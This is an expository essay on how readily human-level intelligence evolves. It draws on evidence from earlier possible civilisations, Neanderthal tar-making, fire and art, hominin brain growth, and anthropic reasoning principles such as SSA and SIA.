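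Chemical traces would spread much further. Humans have released more than half a trillion tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels. This carbon came from living things and contains relatively little carbon-13, so burning it changes the ratio of carbon isotopes in air and seawater, and eventually in rock. The layer of sediment from our time would also show rapid warming, excess metals, many extinctions and the sudden spread of animals such as rats. On the ocean floor, it would be only a few centimetres thick. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) also suggests looking for the remains of large mines.

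Most of these changes can also have natural causes. About 56 million years ago, during the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, a huge release of carbon warmed the Earth by 5 to 7°C. It left almost all the kinds of chemical change that Schmidt and Frank expect from humans, at a comparable size. Volcanic activity probably released the carbon by heating sediments rich in organic matter. The carbon seems to have entered the air more slowly than human emissions do, but in rocks of that age geologists can't reliably distinguish a release lasting a few centuries from one lasting a few thousand years.

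Plastics and other synthetic molecules would be more distinctive, but nobody knows how long they last in sediment, and another species might not make them. A large nuclear war could leave plutonium-244, which has a half-life of 80.8 million years, so about 62 per cent of it would remain after 56 million years. Its absence would rule out only a civilisation that had spread enough of it to be detectable.

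Schmidt and Frank strongly doubt that there was an earlier industrial civilisation. They warn that an imaginary civilisation could explain almost any anomaly, and that it should not become the default when other explanations fail.

The best evidence against an earlier technological civilisation comes from the fossil record. A technological species has ancestors and relatives, so we should find fossils of a group of increasingly large-brained animals that lived before it. As the previous section explained, Mussini found no such group outside the lineages of today's clever animals. He argues that the fossil record would probably have revealed one, since it preserves evidence of families much more reliably than of single species. He also rejects a proposal that a giant Triassic cephalopod arranged the bones of ichthyosaurs, which were dolphin-shaped reptiles, into a work of art. There are simpler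 explanations, and the cephalopods of the time probably weren't intelligent enough.

This makes an earlier industry very unlikely, at least on land and among animals with large skeletons. An industry built by small or soft-bodied animals is harder to rule out. Mussini says that bird fossils are too sparse to track how parrots' brains evolved, so an extinct group of equally clever birds could have escaped notice. A species with human-level intelligence but no industry is harder still to rule out, because it would have left no chemical layer and perhaps no durable tools.

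### Did humans close the niche?

Humans could suppress a rival today. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins, or even among primates, and that our ancestors drove the others to extinction. The next section discusses whether this happened to Neanderthals. For more distant lineages, the problem with this explanation is timing.

Our species is about 300,000 years old, but apes, dolphins, parrots and others have been clever for much longer. Mussini dates the evolution of large brains in dolphins and their relatives to 15 to 20 million years ago, and that of modern parrots' abilities to 30 million years ago or more. For most of that time, our species wasn't there to prevent any of these animals from building a civilisation.

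The size of the problem depends on how long a clever lineage usually takes to reach human-level intelligence. Suppose that n lineages have each been clever for t million years, and that the expected wait in each is w million years. If success is equally likely in any year, the chance that none succeeds is

P = e^(−nt/w)

This estimate uses five lineages (primates, toothed whales, elephants, corvids and parrots) and a rough average of 15 million years for t. If the expected wait in each lineage is 10 million years, the chance that none would have built a technological civilisation before us is only about 1 in 1,800. With a wait of 100 million years, the chance is 47 per cent. Some of these animals may have reached their present abilities more recently. If only the past 5 million years count, the chance for the 10-million-year wait rises to 8 per cent.

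We also don't need pre-emption to explain why no crow or dolphin has built a technological civilisation since humans appeared. If the average wait is 100 million years per lineage, there is only a 1.2 per cent chance that any of the other four lineages would have done so in the past 300,000 years, even if humans had left them alone.

Pre-emption therefore doesn't make it plausible that clever animals usually reach human-level intelligence within a few million years. The timing is compatible with a wait of 100 million years per lineage, which is short compared with the billions of years a planet can stay habitable, but it is equally compatible with a wait of 100 billion years. Mussini expects that we will not be the last technological species on Earth. If the wait is 100 million years and humans disappeared tomorrow, one of the other four lineages would take our place after about 25 million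 years on average.

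## How far did Neanderthals and other extinct humans share our intelligence?

Neanderthals and modern humans inherited most of their abilities from the same ancestors, so Neanderthals don't count as another independent origin of intelligence. But they can help date the last step to human-level intelligence. Genetic estimates put the split between the two lineages at roughly 550,000 to 765,000 years ago. If Neanderthals were capable of open-ended cumulative culture, either the common ancestor was too, or both lineages became capable of it after they split. If Neanderthals were not, only our lineage took the last step, and it did so after the split.

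These possibilities imply different things about how hard the step was. If the common ancestor already had human-level intelligence, its descendants went without a civilisation for more than half a million years, so intelligence was not the main thing they lacked. If both lineages reached it separately, evolving it was probably easy, though only for an animal that already had the common ancestor's large brain and stone tools. If only our lineage reached it, evolving it from that starting point could have been hard. We can't use extinct humans in any of these cases to estimate how likely an ape is to evolve into something like that common ancestor.

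### Five extinct humans

The table compares five groups of extinct humans that overlapped in time with our species. The brain volumes for Neanderthals, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi* come from *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, and the date of the first traces of fire comes from *The discovery of fire by humans*.

| Extinct human | Approximate dates (years ago) | Brain volume | Best-attested behaviour |
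|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million to 110,000 | 550 to 1,250 ml | Handaxes, possible use of fire from 1.5 million years ago |
| Neanderthals | 430,000 to 40,000 | 1,350 to 1,500 ml | Hunting large animals, using fire, making birch tar |
| Denisovans | 200,000 to 40,000 | 1,420 ml (one skull) | Butchering animals on the Tibetan Plateau |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 to 50,000 | 430 ml | Stone tools |
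| *Homo naledi* | 335,000 to 236,000 | 465 to 610 ml | None that researchers agree on |

Until recently, Denisovans were known almost entirely from DNA, teeth and fragments of bone. In 2025 Qiaomei Fu and colleagues recovered Denisovan DNA and proteins from a nearly complete skull from Harbin in China, which is at least 146,000 years old. The skull shows that Denisovans had brains as large as ours, but we still have too little archaeological evidence to judge how they used them.

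Brain volume alone is a poor basis for ranking these species. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues describe an attempt by Michael Beran and others to estimate the scores that extinct humans would get on the Transfer Index, a test of how well an animal adapts when the experimenter switches which choice earns a reward. Beran's team tested 12 genera of living primates and fitted the formula

Transfer Index = 0.05 × brain volume in ml − 7.2

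This gives Neanderthals a score of 60 to 68, as high as ours or higher. But it gives *H. floresiensis* 14, close to a chimpanzee's 13, although *H. floresiensis* made stone tools that no wild chimpanzee makes. Brains of similar volume can evidently support different abilities, so we can't determine from brain size alone whether Neanderthals shared our intelligence.

### Birch tar and ochre glue

Neanderthals made glue from birch bark, which has no visible sap or resin to suggest it could be sticky. The five known pieces of their tar come from Italy, Germany and the Netherlands, according to *A new method for birch tar making*, and the oldest may date from 200,000 years ago. In 2019 Patrick Schmidt and colleagues showed that tar condenses on stones beside burning bark, which someone could discover by accident. Archaeologists had previously thought that making tar required heating the bark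 with very little oxygen, which takes planning.

Schmidt, Koch and colleagues therefore investigated how Neanderthals made two pieces of birch tar from Königsaue in Germany, which are between 45,000 and 80,000 years old (*Production method of the Königsaue birch tar documents cumulative culture in Neanderthals*, 2023). They produced 61 tar samples by five methods that use only Stone Age materials. In two methods they burned bark next to stones and scraped off the tar. In the other three they buried or enclosed the bark and heated it with a separate fire.

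The team then compared how the samples absorbed infrared light. Tar from all three underground methods contained plenty of suberin, a waxy substance in bark, while tar from the other two methods had little or none. Both Königsaue pieces contain suberin, which would not have formed while they lay buried in soil, so they were probably made underground.

A person using an underground method can't see the tar forming or correct mistakes. Schmidt and colleagues argue that Neanderthals must have copied a recipe closely from each other, and that they probably developed it from an easier method above ground. That would be only one step of cumulative culture. The team accepts that five scattered pieces cannot show whether Neanderthals kept improving their methods, as open-ended cumulative culture requires.

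Neanderthals may not have had an earlier method of making tar. *Experimental methods for the Palaeolithic dry distillation of birch bark* reports that a simple roll of bark in hot ashes yields enough tar for a small tool, and suggests that Neanderthals first noticed traces of tar in partly burned rolls. If so, they could have started by making tar in a covered fire.

*Homo sapiens* might also have taught them, since some may have reached southern France by about 54,000 years ago. This is less likely, because archaeologists have not identified birch tar at any Palaeolithic *H. sapiens* site, and the Italian tar may be more than 100,000 years older than our species' first known glue.

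Other researchers have tried to measure how much intelligence tar-making required by counting its steps. Schmidt and Tennie (2024), in *Problems with two recent Petri net analyses of Neanderthal adhesive technology*, object that the analyst decides what counts as a step. One analysis rated making tar with three stones about 120 times as complex as making it with one, but two people new to the three-stone method both succeeded immediately. Tar is better evidence of what Neanderthals learned from each other than of how much they could hold in mind.

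A more elaborate glue comes from Le Moustier in France. *Ochre-based compound adhesives at the Mousterian type-site document complex cognition* (Schmidt, Iovita and colleagues, 2024) reports traces of bitumen and ochre, an iron-rich mineral also used as a pigment, on five stone tools. Ochre made up about 55 per cent of the one sample that could be analysed. In tests with modern materials, this much ochre turned sticky bitumen into a firm grip that left the hand clean. The nearest good sources of the two ingredients lie far apart, so gathering them took considerable effort. But the tools have not been directly dated, and both Neanderthals and *H. sapiens* may have been in the region at the time, so we don't know who made them.

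### Fire at Barnham

In December 2025 a team led by Nick Ashton and Rob Davis of the British Museum reported that humans were making fire at Barnham in Suffolk about 400,000 years ago. The Natural History Museum's *Groundbreaking discovery shows humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier* reports that the team found baked clay, flint handaxes shattered by heat, and two small pieces of iron pyrite, which gives off sparks when struck with flint. Chemical tests showed that repeated fires had heated the clay to more than 700°C. The previous oldest evidence of fire-making, wear marks on flint tools from France, is about 50,000 years old.

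The pyrite distinguishes Barnham from older sites where people may have collected burning wood from wildfires. In *This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making* (Metcalfe, 2025), Ashton says that in 36 years of work in the area, his team has found pyrite only next to the burnt material at Barnham. Wil Roebroeks, an expert on ancient fire, praised the analysis but thought the team was "stretching the evidence". Dennis Sandgathe, who is usually sceptical of such claims, found this one quite compelling, but cautioned that fire-making was probably still very rare.

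Two pyrite fragments are little evidence, but *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis* explains that pyrite crumbles in humid air, so even people who made fire every day might leave none behind. Barnham also has no human fossils that settle who made the fires. The team attributes them to early Neanderthals because of skulls of similar age from other sites, but it can't exclude *Homo heidelbergensis*, another large-brained human.

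Even if early Neanderthals made the fires, later ones may not have known how. At seven Neanderthal sites, Sandgathe and colleagues found fewer burnt stone tools in layers from cold periods than in layers from warm ones, although people need fire most in the cold. They propose that some groups depended on wildfires, which lightning starts less often in cold, dry climates. The evidence from Barnham is consistent with this, because the fires there date from a warm period. According to Science News' *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago*, the archaeologist Marie Soressi thinks people may well have invented fire-making and then lost it because there were so few of them.

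### Pigments, paintings and graves

Art and burial are the usual evidence that Neanderthals thought in symbols. Neanderthals were collecting red ochre at Maastricht in the Netherlands more than 200,000 years ago, but pigments have practical uses too. In 2016 Peter Heyes and colleagues showed that a black mineral Neanderthals gathered in France makes wood easier to light. In 2025 Francesco d'Errico and colleagues described a piece of yellow ochre from Crimea that is harder to explain by practical use. Neanderthals had shaped it to a point and resharpened it, as if to draw with it.

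The strongest claim for Neanderthal painting comes from three caves in Spain. Mineral crusts had grown over the red pigment, and in 2018 Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues dated the crusts by measuring how much of their uranium had decayed into thorium. The oldest crust had formed at least 64,800 years ago, more than 20,000 years before the first accepted evidence of *H. sapiens* in Spain. Critics replied that water can wash uranium out of a crust and make it seem older than it is. They also questioned whether all the dated crusts covered paintings.

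In 2023 Jean-Claude Marquet and colleagues reported patterns of lines that someone had drawn with their fingers on the soft walls of La Roche-Cotard, a cave in France. The lines' minimum age does not depend on dating a crust, because sediment had sealed the entrance at least 57,000 years ago, when Neanderthals were probably the only people in the region. The patterns are simple, with no recognisable animals, but they seem to be deliberate.

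Several Neanderthal skeletons appear to come from graves. The best recent case is a two-year-old from La Ferrassie in France, whose skeleton Antoine Balzeau and colleagues re-examined in 2020. The bones lay in a pit in older sediment and had no marks from animals. The head was higher than the hips, although the ground sloped the other way. This is good evidence of burial, but the child lived about 41,000 years ago, when *H. sapiens* was already in Europe. The "flower burial" at Shanidar in Iraq is weaker evidence, because bees or burrowing rodents could have brought in the pollen.

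If *H. naledi* also buried its dead, burial is a poor guide to human-level intelligence, because the species had a brain little larger than a chimpanzee's. Lee Berger and colleagues claimed in 2023 that it did, based on skeletons deep inside the Rising Star cave system in South Africa. They argued that the bodies lay in pits and that the surrounding sediment had been disturbed. *eLife* published the paper alongside unusually critical reviews. The reviewers did not think the team had shown that anyone dug the pits, or had ruled out natural ways for the bones to become covered.

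In 2024 Kimberly Foecke and colleagues reanalysed the chemical data and found no evidence that the soil in the supposed graves differed from the soil around them. Berger's team responded to its critics with an expanded version of the paper in 2025, but the dispute continues. Other members of the species may have put the bodies in the cave without digging graves, which would still be remarkable.

### What the genes show

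Most Neanderthal proteins were the same as ours. According to *Modern human changes in regulatory regions implicated in cortical development*, fewer than 100 proteins have a change that all living people share and that Neanderthals and Denisovans lacked. *From fossils to mind* reports that all three kinds of human share changes in the protein made by *FOXP2*, a gene involved in speech. But changes in the DNA that controls when genes are active may matter as much as changes in proteins, and their effects are harder to predict.

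The gene *TKTL1* seemed a promising explanation for a difference between Neanderthal and modern human brains. Almost everyone alive has a version whose protein differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues put the two versions into the developing brains of mice, and the modern version produced more of a type of cell that makes neurons. They also edited human stem cells to carry the Neanderthal version and grew them into organoids, small clusters of brain tissue. These had fewer of the neuron-making cells and fewer neurons than unedited organoids.

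But a few living people carry the older version of the gene. *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* found 62 of them in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and reports little effect on the shape of their frontal lobes or their overall cognition. Most of the carriers were women who also had a modern copy. Only 17 people, 16 of them men, had no modern copy. That is too few to rule out a small effect, but the result is good evidence that the gene alone does not separate our minds from those of Neanderthals.

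*NOVA1* affects how cells process the instructions from many other genes. In 2021 Cleber Trujillo and colleagues gave brain organoids the version that Neanderthals and Denisovans had. According to *Brain organoids and genome editing*, these organoids developed more slowly and had more complex surfaces. Tomislav Maricic and colleagues disputed the result and suggested that the editing had accidentally deleted one copy of the gene in some cells. In 2025 another team gave mice the modern human version and found that it changed their calls. Even if this change affected human speech, that would not show that Neanderthals couldn't talk.

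Neanderthals also had children with our ancestors. *Neanderthal-Derived Genetic Variation Shapes Modern Human Cranium and Brain* links the amount of Neanderthal DNA that people of European descent carry to the structure of their visual cortex and a nearby region. Natural selection has removed some Neanderthal DNA from our genome, but not necessarily because it made people less intelligent. Neanderthal populations were small, and harmful mutations of every kind build up in small populations.

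### Did human brains grow gradually or in jumps?

A long series of small increases in brain size would fit a smooth path to human-level intelligence better than a few sudden jumps. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, separated changes within each hominin species from differences between species. They found that most of the growth happened within species, and that it accelerated in more recent lineages. If they are right, brains did not grow mainly because new, larger-brained species repeatedly replaced small-brained ones.

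*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* takes the opposite view. It accepts that brains grew fourfold in about seven million years, from around 350 ml to an average of 1,499 ml in late Palaeolithic *H. sapiens*, but points to long periods in which brain size hardly changed. The disagreement is partly about how to sort fossils into species, because growth between species gets counted as growth within one if researchers group early small skulls with late large ones.

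Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, avoids some of this problem by treating the fossils as one broad lineage. He finds that brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 700,000 years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. Brain size could therefore have grown unevenly without sudden jumps.

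His figures also suggest that brain size could have evolved much faster. The typical change between generations was 0.15 standard deviations. At 25 years per generation, the last period of growth lasted nearly 28,000 generations, enough for a change of about 4,000 standard deviations if every step had gone in the same direction. The actual change was a tiny fraction of this, so the steps must have almost entirely cancelled out, with a slight bias towards larger brains producing the growth. The slow pace probably reflects the disadvantages of large brains or a lack of benefits, rather than a shortage of variation.

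Much of that last period came after our lineage split from the Neanderthals'. Large brains therefore seem to have evolved partly in parallel in the two lineages, which is modest evidence that the final increase in size was easy to evolve. But the shape of the brain changed only in ours. In 2018 Simon Neubauer and colleagues found that the earliest *H. sapiens* had long, low braincases, and that the rounded braincase of living people developed gradually, reaching its present form between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. This is the best physical evidence for a late change in our species, though nobody knows how the new shape affected the mind.

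### How equally clever people can end up with different tools

Two populations with identical minds can have very different technology if one is much smaller. Joseph Henrich modelled this in 2004. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Copies fall short by α on average, but they vary, and a few turn out better than the original. With N learners and a spread of β, average skill improves only if

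N > e^(α/β − 0.577)

The population needs 84 learners when α is five times β, 616 when it is seven times β, and about 4,550 when it is nine times β. A slightly harder skill therefore needs a much larger population. Genetic evidence suggests that Neanderthals lived in small, isolated groups, so they could have lost difficult techniques that larger populations of *H. sapiens* kept. But surveys of recent hunter-gatherers do not consistently find that larger populations have more complex tools, so population size is probably only part of the explanation.

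How often people practise a skill may matter more. Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues (2025), in *Use it or lose it*, modelled a group of Neanderthals who depended on wildfires to light their campfires. The number of experts declines exponentially between wildfires and recovers when the group finds another. If the number falls below one, the skill disappears. With N experts, and a time h in which half of them forget, the group can go without practice for

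h × log₂N

If a group loses half its experts every two years, a group with eight experts keeps the skill for six years. Doubling the number of experts adds only two years, while doubling the time it takes to lose half of them adds six. This explains why the number of experts had the least effect in the model. Irregular gaps between wildfires had the most effect, because one long gap is enough to end the tradition. The model shows that such losses are plausible, but it doesn't establish that Neanderthals suffered them.

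People with modern minds have lost useful skills. An epidemic in the 1820s killed the oldest and most knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, a small group in north-west Greenland. When European explorers arrived a few decades later, the survivors remembered kayaks and bows but could no longer make them. An archaeologist who knew this group only from its tools might well have underestimated its intelligence.

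### One late change, or several clever humans?

*H. sapiens* made figurines, needles and musical instruments on a scale no other human species is known to have matched, which suggests something set our species apart. But this contrast appears mostly within the last 50,000 years, when *H. sapiens* was already about 250,000 years old. Around 100,000 years ago, *H. sapiens* in what is now Israel made stone tools very similar to those of Neanderthals.

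A genetic change 50,000 years ago does not explain the contrast well. Some populations of living people began to separate at least 200,000 years ago, and all of them have human-level intelligence. Unless later interbreeding spread the change everywhere, the genes for that intelligence must be older than the separation. Our ancestors therefore probably had modern minds for at least 150,000 years before their technology clearly surpassed the Neanderthals'. The difference more likely came from culture, climate or population than from a sudden improvement in the brain.

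This removes much of the archaeological case that Neanderthals were less intelligent than us, but it does not prove that they were our equals. Genes that helped our species build on its culture could have evolved between the split from Neanderthals and 200,000 years ago, and could have had little visible effect until populations grew. The absence of a Neanderthal civilisation is only weak evidence of lower intelligence, since *H. sapiens* also went without farming for about 290,000 years.

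Neanderthals probably had human-level intelligence or came close to it. The tar and the cave markings are the best evidence, because other explanations for them are fairly strained, but neither shows culture that kept improving without limit. If Neanderthals had human-level intelligence, the simplest view is that our common ancestor with them had it too, which would make the last step to it at least 550,000 years old. Otherwise, that step is probably between 200,000 and 765,000 years old. Either way, it is recent, which matters for the later discussion of how many hard steps could fit near the end of our history.

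Our species is also more likely to have pre-empted Neanderthals than to have pre-empted crows or dolphins. Mills and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether *H. sapiens* drove Neanderthals to extinction. Our species reached Greece about 210,000 years ago but did not displace Neanderthals until about 40,000 years ago, so any advantage was slow to take effect. If Neanderthals had survived, there might now be two species with human-level intelligence, but they would still be a single test of how easily an ape can evolve it, because they share ancestry.

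## What can observers infer from their own evolution?

Our own lineage is not an independent test of how easily intelligence evolves, because we could not have observed it failing to produce intelligence. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence is gathered only where there are observers. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* compares such effects to fishing with a wide-meshed net, which catches only large fish however many small ones are in the lake. Likewise, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, every evolved civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors, whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

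In his slides, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins have. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it, so finding it here is evidence that it is not so hard. But any planet we live on must have intelligence, however hard it is to evolve. Whether our existence is evidence about how easily intelligence evolves depends on how to reason from the fact that we are observers, which is disputed.

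### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows these rules, but nobody can see into the other rooms. You look at your door and see a number between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

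The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers in a reference class, which here is everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms; if it landed tails, the chance was only 1 per cent. Once you learn that you are in one of those rooms, heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails.

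The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. People usually combine it with SSA, and "SIA" here means the combination. Under SIA, you start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails produces 100 times as many people. Your room number then favours heads by the same factor, so the odds return to even.

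| Rule | Probability of heads before you see your room number | Probability of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 99% (100/101) |
| SIA | 1% (1/101) | 50% |

SIA can seem like common sense. Shulman imagines a radio show that calls one number from the directory if a coin lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is much more likely. But you would have existed even if the show had not called, whereas someone God did not create would never have existed. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, argues that several of the usual arguments for SIA are flawed or inconclusive.

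### Why SIA almost rules out hard intelligence

Suppose that Hard Intelligence, the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ hypothesis, and Non-hard Intelligence seemed equally likely before you considered your own existence. SIA then makes Non-hard Intelligence about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because if it were true, about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets would have observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if the biological evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

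Many people find this absurd, because a philosopher who had never looked at a fossil could reach the same conclusion and ignore almost anything biologists found later. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, discusses a well-known version of this problem, the Presumptuous Philosopher. One theory predicts ten trillion intelligent species in the universe and another predicts ten. If the theories are otherwise equally plausible, SIA makes the first a trillion times as likely, and the philosopher will dismiss almost any experimental evidence against it as fraud or error. Another problem is that if you give any probability above zero to a world with infinitely many observers like you, SIA requires you to be certain that you live in one.

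SSA also has an awkward consequence, the Doomsday Argument. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. That position is more typical if a few hundred billion people will ever live than if hundreds of trillions will, so under SSA, early extinction is more likely than the ordinary evidence suggests. Neal considers this absurd too. SIA cancels the effect, which is one of its main attractions.

Shulman and Bostrom say that SIA might seem to favour an intermediate difficulty, with intelligence usually taking several billion years and evolving fairly reliably, rather than the easiest evolution imaginable. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, there would be more civilisations but fewer that arose as late as ours. A later section discusses a further constraint, the absence of visible aliens.

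Computer simulations could weaken the conclusion a little more. If simulated people can be conscious, a civilisation that spread widely could create vast numbers of people with experiences like ours. Their number would depend mainly on the resources available for computing, and a few civilisations could claim most of those resources. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not so rare that most of these resources go unused.

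### What SSA permits

If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all its members live on planets where intelligence evolved, whether Hard or Non-hard Intelligence is true. Under SSA, our existence therefore favours neither hypothesis.

But there must be at least one success somewhere. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, consider a universe with N sites where life could arise, each with a probability p of producing observers. Their method, which is close to SSA, makes the probability of our evidence proportional to

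1 − (1 − p)^N

The probability that observers evolve somewhere is close to 1 whenever p is well above 1/N, so if there are billions of sites, we can't use our existence to tell whether intelligence evolves at one in ten or one in a million. The probability falls towards zero when p is well below 1/N. If the whole universe had only 10²² living planets, Hard Intelligence would almost certainly mean no observers, so we could reject it. It is compatible with our existence only if the universe has something like 10¹⁰⁰⁰ living planets or more. Neal notes that most cosmological theories of his time favoured an infinite universe, so a universe that large is not far-fetched.

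### Why crows escape the selection effect

Observers must have intelligent ancestors, but they need not have clever neighbours. Suppose that our lineage had a probability h of producing observers, and that the crow lineage had an independent probability r of evolving complex cognition. Among planets where our lineage succeeded, the fraction that also have clever crows is

(h × r) / h = r

Because h cancels, however small it is, finding clever crows is ordinary evidence about r. The same calculation for our own lineage gives h / h = 1, which contains no information about h.

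Planets with more clever lineages have more chances to produce observers, so observers tend to see more clever lineages than the average planet has. In a simple model, they can correct for this by leaving out their own lineage. Suppose that each planet has 51 lineages, each with a 10 per cent chance of evolving complex cognition, and that each clever lineage then has the same tiny chance of producing a civilisation. The average planet has 5.1 clever lineages, while observers find an average of 6 on their own planet. Once they leave out their own lineage, they find an average of 5 among the other 50, which matches the true rate of 10 per cent.

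Shulman and Bostrom base their convergence argument on this. Before learning about clever animals, we would have given some probability to the idea that evolving complex cognition is the main obstacle to human-level intelligence. But complex cognition also evolved outside our ancestry, which makes that much less likely. We should therefore lower our overall probability that intelligence is hard to evolve, though it may still be hard for other reasons.

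### An example with 50 other lineages

An invented example shows how strong this kind of evidence can be. Suppose that 50 lineages besides ours had a similar opportunity to evolve complex cognition, and that 5 did. If each had an independent chance r, the probability of this result is proportional to r⁵ × (1 − r)⁴⁵. Comparing a chance of 0.1 with a chance of 0.001 gives

(0.1 / 0.001)⁵ × (0.9 / 0.999)⁴⁵ ≈ 9 × 10⁷

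The result favours 0.1 over 0.001 by about 90 million to one. The five successes alone would favour it by ten billion to one, but the 45 failures reduce this about 110-fold. Someone who initially thought 0.001 a million times as likely as 0.1 should now think 0.1 about 90 times as likely as 0.001.

Now suppose that none of the 50 lineages reached human-level intelligence. For the chance of reaching that level, the comparison is

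(0.999 / 0.9)⁵⁰ ≈ 185

This favours a chance of 0.001 over 0.1, but by a far smaller factor, because any one lineage would probably fail even if its chance were 0.1. The failures also give almost no evidence about how far below 0.001 the chance might be, since they favour one in a trillion over 0.001 by a factor of only 1.05.

Taken at face value, the two results suggest that complex cognition evolves easily but human-level intelligence does not, which is the late-barrier reading. Both results depend on the assumptions that other lineages had the opportunity to succeed and that they succeeded or failed independently.

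Pre-emption weakens the evidence from the failures. If the first species to reach human-level intelligence always prevents others from doing so, every such species will find itself alone, and the factor of 185 falls to 1. Suppose instead that pre-emption is incomplete, and that a lineage which would otherwise have reached human-level intelligence has a probability v of doing so where we could see it. The factor is then

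((1 − 0.001v) / (1 − 0.1v))⁵⁰

This is about 13 if v is one half and 1.6 if v is one tenth. We could still learn something from the date of the first success, because if intelligence evolves easily, it should have appeared early. The next section examines the timing.

Shulman and Bostrom compare the correction for pre-emption to the correction some researchers make for disasters that would have left no observers. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that such disasters do not bias the historical record. Even if he is right, humans could have prevented rivals from evolving, so the absence of rivals would remain weak evidence.

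The successes are weaker evidence if the lineages are not independent. If two of the five successes had a single cause, they should count as one, and the factor falls from 90 million to about 900,000. With two independent successes it is about 90, and with only one it is 0.9, which is no evidence for the higher chance. However, the failures may also be related. If the 45 failures count as only 10 independent ones, a single success favours the higher chance, 0.1, by 35 to one.

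Our own ancestors may also have needed whatever helped the other lineages. If so, observers would always find that it had happened, even if it was extremely improbable, as with the inherited innovations discussed earlier.

### Did one asteroid help them all?

Primates, whales, elephants, crows and parrots all acquired their present abilities after the extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. If the extinction made this possible, their abilities and ours all depended on one event.

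Some evidence supports such a connection. Relative brain size in mammals and birds changed most after the extinction. SciTechDaily reports that whales and primates were among the groups whose relative brain size changed after a later shift in climate, 23 to 33 million years ago. Both events affected many lineages at once. But after the extinction, mammals' brains at first became smaller relative to their bodies, so if the extinction helped, it probably did so by opening niches in which larger brains later became useful.

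A shared event can make intelligence look easier to evolve than it is, but only in proportion to how improbable the event was. Asteroids of that size hit the Earth roughly once every 100 million years, so a planet with life could easily have several impacts. Even if only one planet in a hundred had an impact of the right size at a useful time, intelligence would be 100 times rarer than the animal record suggests, not 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times. The correction would be smaller still if, as Conway Morris thinks, mammals would have displaced the dinosaurs anyway. The five successes therefore shouldn't be treated as independent, but the objection gives little reason to think that intelligence is extraordinarily hard to evolve.

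### Which observers belong in the reference class?

SSA's answer depends on the reference class. If the class contains only beings with exactly our memories, all its members remember clever crows, whether such crows are common or rare in the universe. The convergence argument then fails, because it works only if the class includes observers on planets without clever birds. If the class contains all animals, our own intelligence becomes evidence that a large share of animals are intelligent, so SSA no longer treats Hard and Non-hard Intelligence equally.

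Shulman uses planets with civilisations as the reference class, which seems natural for this question and makes the convergence argument work. But Neal objects that no fact about the world makes one reference class correct, so the choice should not affect our factual beliefs.

He supports this with a thought experiment about beings made of plasma that live in the atmosphere of every star. Suppose we are unsure whether intelligent life evolves on planets around all stars or around only one in a hundred. For the beings in our Sun, finding humans on a nearby planet is ordinary evidence, and it favours the first theory by 100 to one. But if we apply SSA only to beings from planets, our existence favours neither theory, so we would disagree with the plasma beings even if we and they had shared all our information.

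Putting both groups in one class removes the disagreement, but then the answer depends on how many plasma beings there are, which seems irrelevant to how often life evolves on planets. SIA avoids both problems. This is a strong argument against using SSA alone, though it doesn't make SIA's extreme conclusions any easier to believe.

### Can we do without either principle?

Neal proposes dropping both principles and using all our evidence, including all our memories. We would judge each hypothesis by how probable it makes the existence, somewhere, of someone with exactly our memories. If there are C civilisations and each has a tiny chance ε of producing such a person, the probability is about εC. Making civilisations a thousand times as common therefore makes our evidence a thousand times as likely. This method usually gives the same result as SIA but doesn't need a reference class.

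Neal adds a limit, because other civilisations could have colonised the Earth before we evolved or made themselves known to us. If p is the chance that someone with your memories evolves when nobody interferes, and kp is the expected number of species that would interfere, the probability that such a person exists is

p × e^(−kp)

This rises with p until the expected number of interfering species reaches one, and then falls. His method therefore favours higher estimates of how common intelligence is, but only up to the point where we should expect to have encountered another intelligent species.

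*Anthropics* argues that this method is inconsistent over time. Suppose the universe contains either a few or many identical copies of you. Someone with your memories exists in both cases, so at first the evidence favours neither. Once the copies have had different random experiences, your particular memories are more likely to exist if there are many copies. You know in advance that you will come to favour many copies, whatever you experience, but the method doesn't let you favour them now.

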